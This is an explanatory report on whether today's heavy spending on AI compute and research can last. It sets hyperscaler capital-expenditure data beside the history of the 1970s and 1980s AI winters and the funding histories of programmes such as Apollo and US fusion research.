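# Will large-scale spending on AI research last for decades?

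## How much is being spent on AI, and who pays?

Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on specialised chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and on the data centres that house them. AI has been a research field since the 1950s, and for most of that time governments, universities and a few corporate laboratories paid for it, in sums too small to show up in national accounts. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 set off an investment boom, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that this spending will continue.

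Most of the money buys compute, which means both the computing work of training, testing or running AI models and the hardware that does it. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them) are among the heaviest users. Companies record spending on chips, buildings and power equipment as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets. Most of that capex comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, mainly Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

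### What it would mean for the spending to last

Annual spending can keep growing, level off at a high level, or fall by half or more. People who call spending "sustained" sometimes mean that it will keep growing and sometimes only that it will stay high. Forecasts that extrapolate the recent growth of compute depend on continued growth in spending, but a research community that mainly wants salaries and machine time could do well if spending levelled off. The numerical test for an AI winter, a period of reduced interest in AI and funding for it, is a fall of at least 50% in annual investment. A smaller dip counts as levelling off.

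The five hyperscalers' capex is forecast to be about $755 billion in 2026. Half of that is roughly what they spent in 2025, a record at the time. Spending could therefore fall enough to count as an AI winter by that test and still be higher than in any year before 2025.

Funder patience is how long a funder keeps paying before the promised result arrives, and how much loss or disappointment they accept while waiting. Public attention is how much people notice and discuss a subject, whether or not they approve of it. Public tolerance is whether people accept a programme's costs or act to stop it through votes, permits or protest.

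Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. They may then state the risk as a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. Small hazard rates add up over decades. At a constant 5% a year, for example, the chance of going twenty years without the event is only about 36%.

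### The capital expenditure of five companies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, provides the most careful public series. It compiles the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure from company filings and compares it with US gross domestic product (GDP).

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
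|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Total as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Spending was flat between 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The forecast for 2026 implies a further rise of 98%. The five companies' total was equivalent to 3.3% of all private fixed investment in the United States in 2022, and reaches almost 14% in the 2026 forecast. As a share of GDP, it passes the peak of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

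The columns differ in reliability. The figures up to 2025 come from annual reports, although Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years end mid-year, so their figures do not cover calendar years. For 2026, Wachter and Wachter mostly used the companies' own forecasts. Microsoft files no annual forecast, so they pieced together a range from quarterly filings and analysts' notes. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so they built that column from signed contracts, leases and statements about demand. Microsoft, for example, had $92.7 billion of leases signed but not yet begun in June 2025, and $196.6 billion by March 2026. Such commitments make higher spending likely, but the 2027 total remains an estimate.

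The GDP shares also overstate AI's share of the US economy. The companies report worldwide spending, while GDP counts only US output. Their capex also covers things other than AI. Amazon's $200 billion, for example, includes robotics, low-orbit satellites and retail warehouses. If none of the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 was for AI, and they still spend that much on other things, then AI accounts for roughly $600 billion of the 2026 forecast, or 1.9% of US GDP.

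The table omits some AI spending. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and four "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI data centres, spent about $38 billion in 2025 on top of the five-company total. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, add that hyperscalers increasingly lease data-centre capacity, so headline capex may understate the build-out by a growing amount. The true level of spending is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a fifth or more, but no plausible correction would remove the growth.

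Capex guidance has risen since Wachter and Wachter wrote. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance totals $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion for the same four in the table. Adding $65 billion for Oracle would bring the total to $785–805 billion, or about 2.5% of US GDP.

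Other counts of the same quarter differ slightly. The *Financial Times*, as relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, gave $207 billion for the four. Nearly all of the gap comes from Amazon's figure, in which Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle and gets $230.4 billion, more than double the year before.

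Microsoft made the only downward revision, from $175 billion to $170 billion, and blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late. Fitzgerald assigns the $170 billion to 2026, but the Taiwanese report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (聯合新聞網) assigns it to 2027.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, slightly more than Wachter and Wachter estimate. SpaceX could add substantially to that total, as Finance.ua reports that it plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027. That plan deserves some caution because the company budgeted only $88 billion for 2026.

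Much of this equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking gear, which the company gives a useful life of six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to forty years. If a hyperscaler levels off its spending, it will therefore have to use a growing share of that spending to replace old machines.

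### How much of this is research

Capital expenditure figures do not show how much is spent on AI research, because the same chips can run experiments one day and serve customers the next. Training is the process of producing a model from data. Before a final training run, researchers make many smaller runs to find out which methods work. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training and experiments are research and development (R&D), while inference for customers is closer to production.

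Most AI compute is not used for frontier research. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's operational stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, assuming chips take one quarter to install. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used the equivalent of about 6.1 million, or 38%. The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which share their chips between frontier AI and other businesses. The remaining chips serve cloud customers, smaller model developers, and the recommender systems that choose advertisements and posts.

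Among the frontier companies, OpenAI has the longest spending record. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, it spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1 billion on research compute (spread over several years), and $1.8 billion on inference. R&D compute therefore came to more than twice inference. By 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute that year, and press reports put the company's total cloud bill at $16 billion.

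Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved in the opposite direction. It published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The remainder, about 7%, is an upper estimate for free access.

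Part of this split is Tom's Hardware's estimate, and Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates its shared machines. The R&D figure includes staff use of Claude for ordinary work, so it somewhat overstates research spending. Anthropic also said that demand exceeded its compute, which limited how much it could spend on serving customers. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that serving customers must steadily crowd out research as an AI company grows.

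The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of R&D spending. OpenAI used most of its R&D compute in 2024 for research and experiments, and Epoch AI found that final training runs also took a small share at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

If the five leading developers use between 38% and 50% of the world's AI compute, and half to two-thirds of their use is R&D, then frontier research takes between a fifth and a third of the total. This crude estimate assumes that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI divide their compute much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which may be wrong.

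Research spending looks even smaller in dollars per year. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 (about $9 billion) and Anthropic's ($4.1 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports) total about $13 billion, while the hyperscalers' capex that year was $381 billion. Some of the gap arises because a hyperscaler records the price of a chip when it pays for it, while the developer that rents the chip pays over several years. But the figures also mean that sustaining the build-out is different from sustaining the research. Hyperscalers could cut construction sharply while AI companies kept renting chips for experiments, and an AI company short of cash could drop experiments and keep its paying customers.

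### The funders

Free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure, shows how far a company can fund a build-out itself. Until recently, the hyperscalers could do this easily. Outside money now matters more and comes from several kinds of funder.

- Hyperscalers are the largest direct payers. They use cash from advertising, software, cloud rental and retail, although a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* found that the capex of the five, at $556.9 billion, slightly exceeded their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026.
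- Shareholders pay by going without. The same five companies returned 9.3% of their operating cash through dividends and share buybacks in those nine months, down from 27.4% a year earlier. Shareholders also buy new stock: SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed in June 2026.
- Lenders buy the companies' bonds and finance data centres that the hyperscalers then rent. They expect interest and repayment, and gain nothing extra if AI succeeds beyond expectations.
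- Venture funds, and sovereign funds that invest a state's wealth, buy stakes in AI companies that have not yet listed. They accept years of losses in the hope of a large gain later.
- Governments pay for university research, public computing centres and military projects, and they buy AI services for their own use.
- Philanthropies support academic work and research on AI safety that companies have less reason to fund. Their grants are tiny beside the cost of data centres.

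Adding up each funder's contribution would count some dollars twice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A dollar that Amazon invests in Anthropic can come back to Amazon as rent for chips. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

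Customers' payments have also become large enough to matter. They are usually measured as a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year rather than the revenue booked in any year. Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 implied a run rate of about $46 billion, but the company booked $16.3 billion in the whole first half. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026.

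Public budgets for AI research are much smaller than corporate spending on AI. The US government's civilian agencies have spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, not counting defence. The European Commission says it contributes about €1 billion a year, and member states also fund their own national programmes. China publishes no comparable total. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research was roughly $2 billion to $8 billion in 2018. The figure has probably risen since, but even five times the upper estimate, or $40 billion, would be less than Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

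It is fairer to compare research grants with a single developer's compute bill than with spending on data centres. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about twice what the US civilian agencies and the European Commission together spend on AI research in a year.

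## Why was AI research funding cut in the 1970s and again around 1990?

AI researchers have lost funding several times, and popular histories group those losses into two AI winters, usually dating the first to 1974–1980 and the start of the second to 1987. Disappointing results contributed to both, but so did a change in American defence policy, cheaper computers, and the cost of maintaining the software that companies had bought.

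### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. US agencies began funding it heavily in 1954, after researchers from Georgetown University and IBM publicly translated 49 Russian sentences using a program with a 250-word vocabulary. The agencies wanted quick translations of Soviet documents, and researchers predicted breakthroughs soon.

Ten years later the agencies had doubts about machine translation. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF, a civilian funder of basic research) and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to examine it. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The agencies had spent about $20 million by then, roughly $200 million in today's money. They withdrew their funding,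 and American research on the subject stayed small for more than a decade.

ALPAC could easily compare machine translation with human translators, who offered the same service at a known price. Most AI research had no such competitor, so its funders had to judge promises of distant results.

### The Pentagon's turn to military research

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, that ARPA supported well-connected groups without competitive review and did not ask them for specific results. Researchers promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do every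 human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years.

Congress ended this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many legislators thought the armed forces had too much influence over university research. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose, and an explicit limit on ARPA itself followed in 1973, according to Haigh. ARPA became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", and the NSF took over more of the basic research. AI groups that had relied on open-ended grants had to show how their work would benefit the armed forces.

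In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding, and its officials hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built one that understood English only if the speaker put the words in certain orders, and DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed exaggeration, which he said grew because researchers who had failed to deliver on one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next. He recalled hearing that DARPA meant to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing.

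*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a 1984 conference panel, records a milder account from Ron Ohlander of DARPA. He said that the agency had dropped the speech programme to free money for new things, and that most of its AI work had stayed intact. Ohlander had not been at DARPA at the time and was relaying what colleagues had told him. Still, his account suggests that the agency cut particular projects deeply without abandoning the field. DARPA resumed heavy spending on AI in 1983, about ten years after the cuts.

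### The Lighthill report

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, which distributed government money to universities, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. According to Haigh, the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. The council had therefore largely made its decision before the review, so the report is weaker evidence of scientific failure than its reputation suggests.

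In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he opposed uniting them in a general science of machine intelligence. He wrote that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers had promised. His best-known technical objection was "combinatorial explosion". Each extra step in a problem multiplies the number of possibilities a program has to search, so a method that solves a toy problem can be useless on a real one.

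The objection had substance, because mathematicians studying the difficulty of computing problems found in the same period that many of AI's central problems had no known method that was both fast and general. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, nevertheless calls Lighthill's pessimism unfounded, because methods developed since the 1990s could handle problems orders of magnitude larger than before. Funders in 1973 would have had to keep paying for about twenty years before seeing those methods.

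Lighthill defended his view in a televised debate with John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory. McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a century without fully understanding it. McCarthy recalled, in an account Menzies reprints, that Lighthill answered it was time to give up on turbulence too. Other specialists in fluids kept studying it and made considerable advances.

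The British government ended its support for AI at nearly all universities, though work continued at a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding did not return until the Alvey Programme a decade later.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that there was no "first AI winter" in the 1970s. He accepts that a few famous laboratories suffered, but thinks their experience has distorted the history because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. He also doubts that Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory set off cuts in other countries.

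His main evidence is the growth in membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's collection of digitised English texts during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

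These figures measure interest in AI more than funding. Joining SIGART cost little, so it could gain members even while large grants shrank. The comparison with the ACM may also exaggerate AI's success, because computing was attracting many more young people. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reports that US universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. At that rate, the number of graduates would grow by a factor of about 2.5 in five years. SIGART's membership grew by a factor of 2.8 between 1973 and 1978, so AI did little more than keep pace with computer science as a whole.

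It is still hard to say that AI went through a winter in the 1970s when it was keeping pace with a boom. Britain and some American laboratories had severe cuts, but these figures don't suggest that total investment in AI fell by half. The decade is therefore a doubtful case to include when using past winters to estimate a base rate.

### Governments spend again

Fear of Japanese competition brought public money back to AI. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason logically and that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford campaigned for an American response. Haigh recounts Feigenbaum's warning that without massive public investment the United States would lose computing to Japan, as it had lost television and motorcycle manufacturing.

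DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, though part of that went to chips and supercomputers. Britain's Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 with £350 million from government and industry, and also covered more than AI. The European Community started a research programme, ESPRIT.

To win over Congress, DARPA promised that its Strategic Computing programme would have direct military applications, and chose a self-driving vehicle as one test. The plan relied on existing methods in vision, language and reasoning working on a large scale once the hardware improved. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts under President Reagan reduced the effort further. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose history of the programme Haigh quotes, write that the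 agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". AI lost much of its priority at DARPA as they moved the agency's computer research towards high-performance machines for numerical work.

Some of the promised results arrived after DARPA had lost patience. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab group had worked on autonomous driving with DARPA funding. In 1995, according to Menzies, its system steered a van for all but 52 miles of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while people worked the brake and accelerator. DARPA also claimed that AI planning software had saved more money in the 1991 Gulf War than the agency had ever spent on AI research. DARPA had an interest in making that claim, but the software was in real use.

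Japan and Britain had planned their programmes for a fixed term and did not cancel them midway. Japan's Fifth Generation project closed in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals, and the British government did not fund a second phase of Alvey.

### The expert-systems boom and the warning of 1984

Companies were also spending heavily, mainly on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist for a correction. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives estimates of around $1 billion for commercial investment in 1985.

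The most famous example was XCON, which almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems cited. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, used it to turn customers' orders into complete machine configurations. XCON started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

The term "AI winter" became known through a 1984 panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the discussion by describing a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling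 that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely.

In the panel transcript that McDermott and colleagues published, no speaker said that pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, who end serious research. Later retellings attribute this theory of AI winters to the panel. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about large companies that were setting up AI groups with staff who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense, and government money for research to dry up.

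Others on the panel were calmer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointment would drive funders away. He thought customers who got something useful, though less than they had hoped for, would learn from it and try again. Ohlander expected some companies to fail but thought enough projects would succeed to keep the government interested. A man in the audience from one of America's fifty largest companies said his AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

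### How the market collapsed

Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce human experts, but many found the software too expensive to keep running. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain the rules and infrastructure of its internal systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

Expert systems also gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense and could not learn from experience. Even a good one might save little, because it often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Senator's example is medical diagnosis, which takes up a small share of a doctor's work. Several start-ups sold "shells", expert systems without any rules in them, but most of the cost of building a system came from gathering the rules.

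Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. The market for these machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed separately in 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems, which sold to far more customers, had become a good and much cheaper substitute.

The expert-systems market collapsed for reasons beyond hype. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups with close university ties sold both in the same period. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because their products became standard business tools. Oracle and its rivals later built rule-processing into their databases, so part of the expert-systems technology remained in use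 after the market for it collapsed.

The best-known start-ups took longer to disappear than the usual story implies, though they had lost their prospects of rapid growth long before. According to Senator, larger companies bought Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation in 1998 and 1999, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

These events fit Schank's fears better than John McDermott's confidence. A company could value an expert system and still be unable to afford it, which McDermott had not considered. But there is little sign that complaints from company presidents influenced DARPA, whose own projects had given it reasons to spend its money elsewhere.

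### Hendler's explanation

The AI researcher James Hendler argued in 2008 that several causes had met in the 1980s. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises three of them:

- The US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s. The damage took five to ten years to appear, because projects that it had already approved ran their course.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. The field therefore got little credit for its successes.
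- Computers that could run AI programs became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the position of those who had controlled the expensive ones.

The collapse of the Lisp machines fits the point about hardware well. Schank's 1984 remarks partly support the point about disowned successes, since he insisted that commercial systems were only "derivatives" of AI and that real AI was the science of the mind. The claim that the 1970s cuts had a delayed effect is harder to accept. Ten years after 1974, money was plentiful, and a DARPA representative had complained to Schank that there were too few researchers to spend it on. The cuts may have contributed to that shortage, but Haigh's membership figures are evidence against this.

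### How deep the second winter was, and how long it lasted

No continuous record of total AI investment covers these years, so the size of the fall has to be inferred from other measures. Menzies plots attendance at the AAAI conference, which rose sharply to a peak in the mid-1980s and held steady at a much lower level from 1995. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the boom had brought the association substantial income from attendance, trade shows and advertising. He helped the association invest the money, and its savings helped it through the lean years.

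In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference for AI systems in practical use. Senator counted its papers for each year:

| | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on deployed systems | 30 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Of these, with "expert" in the title | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The number of accepted papers fell by almost half in four years and then stabilised. Programme committees decide how many papers to accept, so this number is only a rough guide to activity, but the timing of its fall matches the attendance record. AAAI still had about 13,000 members in 1990, and the scientific community shrank far less than the trade show around it.

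The date of recovery depends on the measure. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that people were still worried about a winter in 1993–95. Senator dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s, around the time conference attendance steadied. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. In his data from Google's texts, mentions of AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still declining.

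Some of that long decline reflected a change of name. Haigh explains in another column for Communications of the ACM that researchers who revived neural networks, the approach behind today's models, usually called their work "machine learning". AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide. Even so, the disappearance of the Lisp-machine market and DARPA's change of direction make it plausible that American AI investment fell by more than half. The evidence for the 1970s does not make a fall that large plausible.

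### What is different today

According to Haigh, a few officials could do so much damage to early AI because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had no products with clear commercial potential that might attract other sponsors. Private companies, their investors and their customers now pay far more than governments do, so a law like the Mansfield Amendment would hurt universities but could not stop most of the spending. But compute is still expensive, and five hyperscalers buy a large share of it.

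Today's hardware suppliers are also stronger. Senator notes that Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies make today's AI chips and connect them to ordinary computing systems. A rival with more customers is therefore less likely to overtake them the way Sun overtook the makers of Lisp machines.

Another winter is possible even with private money and paying customers, because the expert-systems industry had both. Its customers left when they learned what the systems cost to maintain. Today developers maintain the models, so their customers avoid much of the work that DEC's 59 specialists did. But many of those customers pay by usage and can quickly cut their spending if the results disappoint them.

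## How long did other large government technology programmes keep their funding?

Some large government technology programmes kept their funding for decades, while others lost it within a few years of their largest budget. The table compares eight programmes outside AI. A fall to half the peak budget, after inflation, is close to the numerical test for an AI winter.

| Programme | Launch | Years from launch to peak | Years from peak to half | Goal met? | What ended or preserved the money |
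|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Moon landings | 1961 | 5 | About 4 | Yes, in 1969 | NASA had reached its goal, and other needs competed for the money |
| US magnetic fusion | 1951 | 26 | 14 | No | Oil became cheaper, and Congress had less to spend |
| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987 | 6 | Less than 1 | No | Costs rose, and foreign partners did not pay |
| US fast breeder reactors | Late 1960s | About 10 | About 7 | No | Uranium stayed cheap, and costs rose |
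| US Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980 | 0 | 4–5 | No | Oil prices fell |
| Human Genome Project | 1990 | About 13 | Not by 2024 | Yes, in 2003 | Its data were useful early, and a permanent institute kept the budget |
| US cancer research | 1971 | About 32 | Not by 2024 | Partly | Patients, hospitals and universities across the country supported it |
| CERN | 1954 | About 20 | Not by 2024 | Yes, several times | A treaty committed member states to pay |

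Breeder reactors produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation subsidised plants that made liquid fuel and gas from coal and oil shale, and Congress gave the corporation most of its money at the start. The Human Genome Project read the full sequence of human DNA. The cancer row covers the National Cancer Institute, which Congress greatly expanded through the National Cancer Act of 1971. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

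The fusion row is the most reliable. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a study for the research service of the US Congress, lists the programme's funding back to 1951. NASA's appropriations for Apollo fell from about $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966 to $1.7 billion in fiscal 1970, which was slightly less than half the 1966 amount after inflation. The dates for breeder reactors, synthetic fuels and CERN could be wrong by a few years. The genome row includes the budget of the institute that continued the work after 2003.

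### Apollo

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, after asking whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviet Union there. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the government spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

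An early peak is normal for a project of this kind. Rockets and spacecraft took about two-thirds of Apollo's money, and NASA had to design and build them before anyone could fly. But the budget also fell because NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, even though it had already built much of the hardware. By its 1973 budget proposal, NASA considered the programme's objectives accomplished and requested no more funding for it.

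Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* calculates that the whole lunar effort, including the earlier Gemini flights and robotic probes, would have cost $702 billion in 2019 if it had taken the same share of the economy as in the 1960s. That is about 3.3% of one year's GDP, spread over more than a decade. The five hyperscalers' worldwide capex is forecast to equal 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 alone.

*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) compared polls from the period and found that support for Apollo was lukewarm at best, though many people remember it as popular. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and only 16% wanted to increase it. Three and a half years later, 40% wanted a cut and 14% an increase. Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought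 Apollo was worth the cost only once, in July 1969, when the first landing brought the figure to 53%.

Launius warns that the results depend heavily on how pollsters worded the question. He also writes that about 80% of the public had favoured the existing level of space funding since 1965, which is hard to reconcile with a third wanting cuts. In most of Gallup's 1960s polls, less than half the public thought the Moon landing was worth the cost, but this is not independent confirmation because Launius used Gallup's data.

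Still, judging by the polls, Apollo probably did not depend on majority support for its cost. In 1966, when its funding peaked, twice as many people wanted to cut the space budget as wanted to increase it. Apollo attracted enormous public attention, but the public tolerated the expense without much enthusiasm. Launius attributes the decision to go to the Moon to the crises of the Cold War, when spaceflight served as a substitute for military confrontation.

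Human spaceflight has more public support now than it did during Apollo, but less money. In a poll taken just after the launch of Artemis II, part of NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, Americans said by 62% to 34% that the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs (Edwards-Levy, *Would you go to the moon?*). Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, expects Artemis to spend about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars.

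### Fusion

Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as stars do. The US government began secret research on fusion in 1951 and spent modestly on it for two decades. The energy crises of the 1970s then led Congress to increase annual funding from $144 million in fiscal 1973 to $815 million in fiscal 1977, in 2000 dollars.

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the agency in charge, set out five funding paths in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The slowest funded research at an arbitrary level, and ERDA warned that it might never produce a practical power station. The fastest met every reasonable funding request immediately and aimed for a demonstration reactor around 1990, at a total cost of $20.1 billion. The table compares the other three paths with what Congress paid. Yearly figures are in millions of 1978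 dollars, including the last row, which is converted from Rowberg's figures.

| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 | 1978 | 1982 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | 303 | 403 | 613 |
| Aggressive (ERDA's reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion | 410 | 755 | 746 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | 437 | 949 | 1,329 |
| Paid by Congress | None | – | 325 | 322 | 173 |

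Congress initially funded the programme at slightly above the moderate path. Funding fell below that path in 1980, and by 1990 it was less than 30% of what the path required. Between 1978 and 1998 Congress spent about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, compared with $15.5 billion in ERDA's reference case.

ERDA's plan did not promise a reactor in return for funding. Its dates assumed good experimental results at each stage, and ERDA said that more pessimistic assumptions would change them substantially. The research also took longer than ERDA had hoped. By 2000, the best machines had produced about 0.6 times as much fusion power as they needed to heat the fuel, while a working reactor must produce more than ten times the heating power. Advocates of fusion often cite the plan to argue that there are no fusion power stations because Congress refused to pay for them. Congress did provide less than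 the plan called for, and more money would probably have brought results sooner, but nobody can say whether it would have produced a power station by 1998.

Good results did not protect the fusion budget. The power produced in fusion experiments rose by a factor of nearly one trillion over about thirty years, but the budget fell for most of that time. Rowberg gives more weight to outside pressures, such as the federal budget and the country's energy situation, than to results. Congress had funded fusion generously when energy seemed scarce, but concern about scarcity faded in the 1980s.

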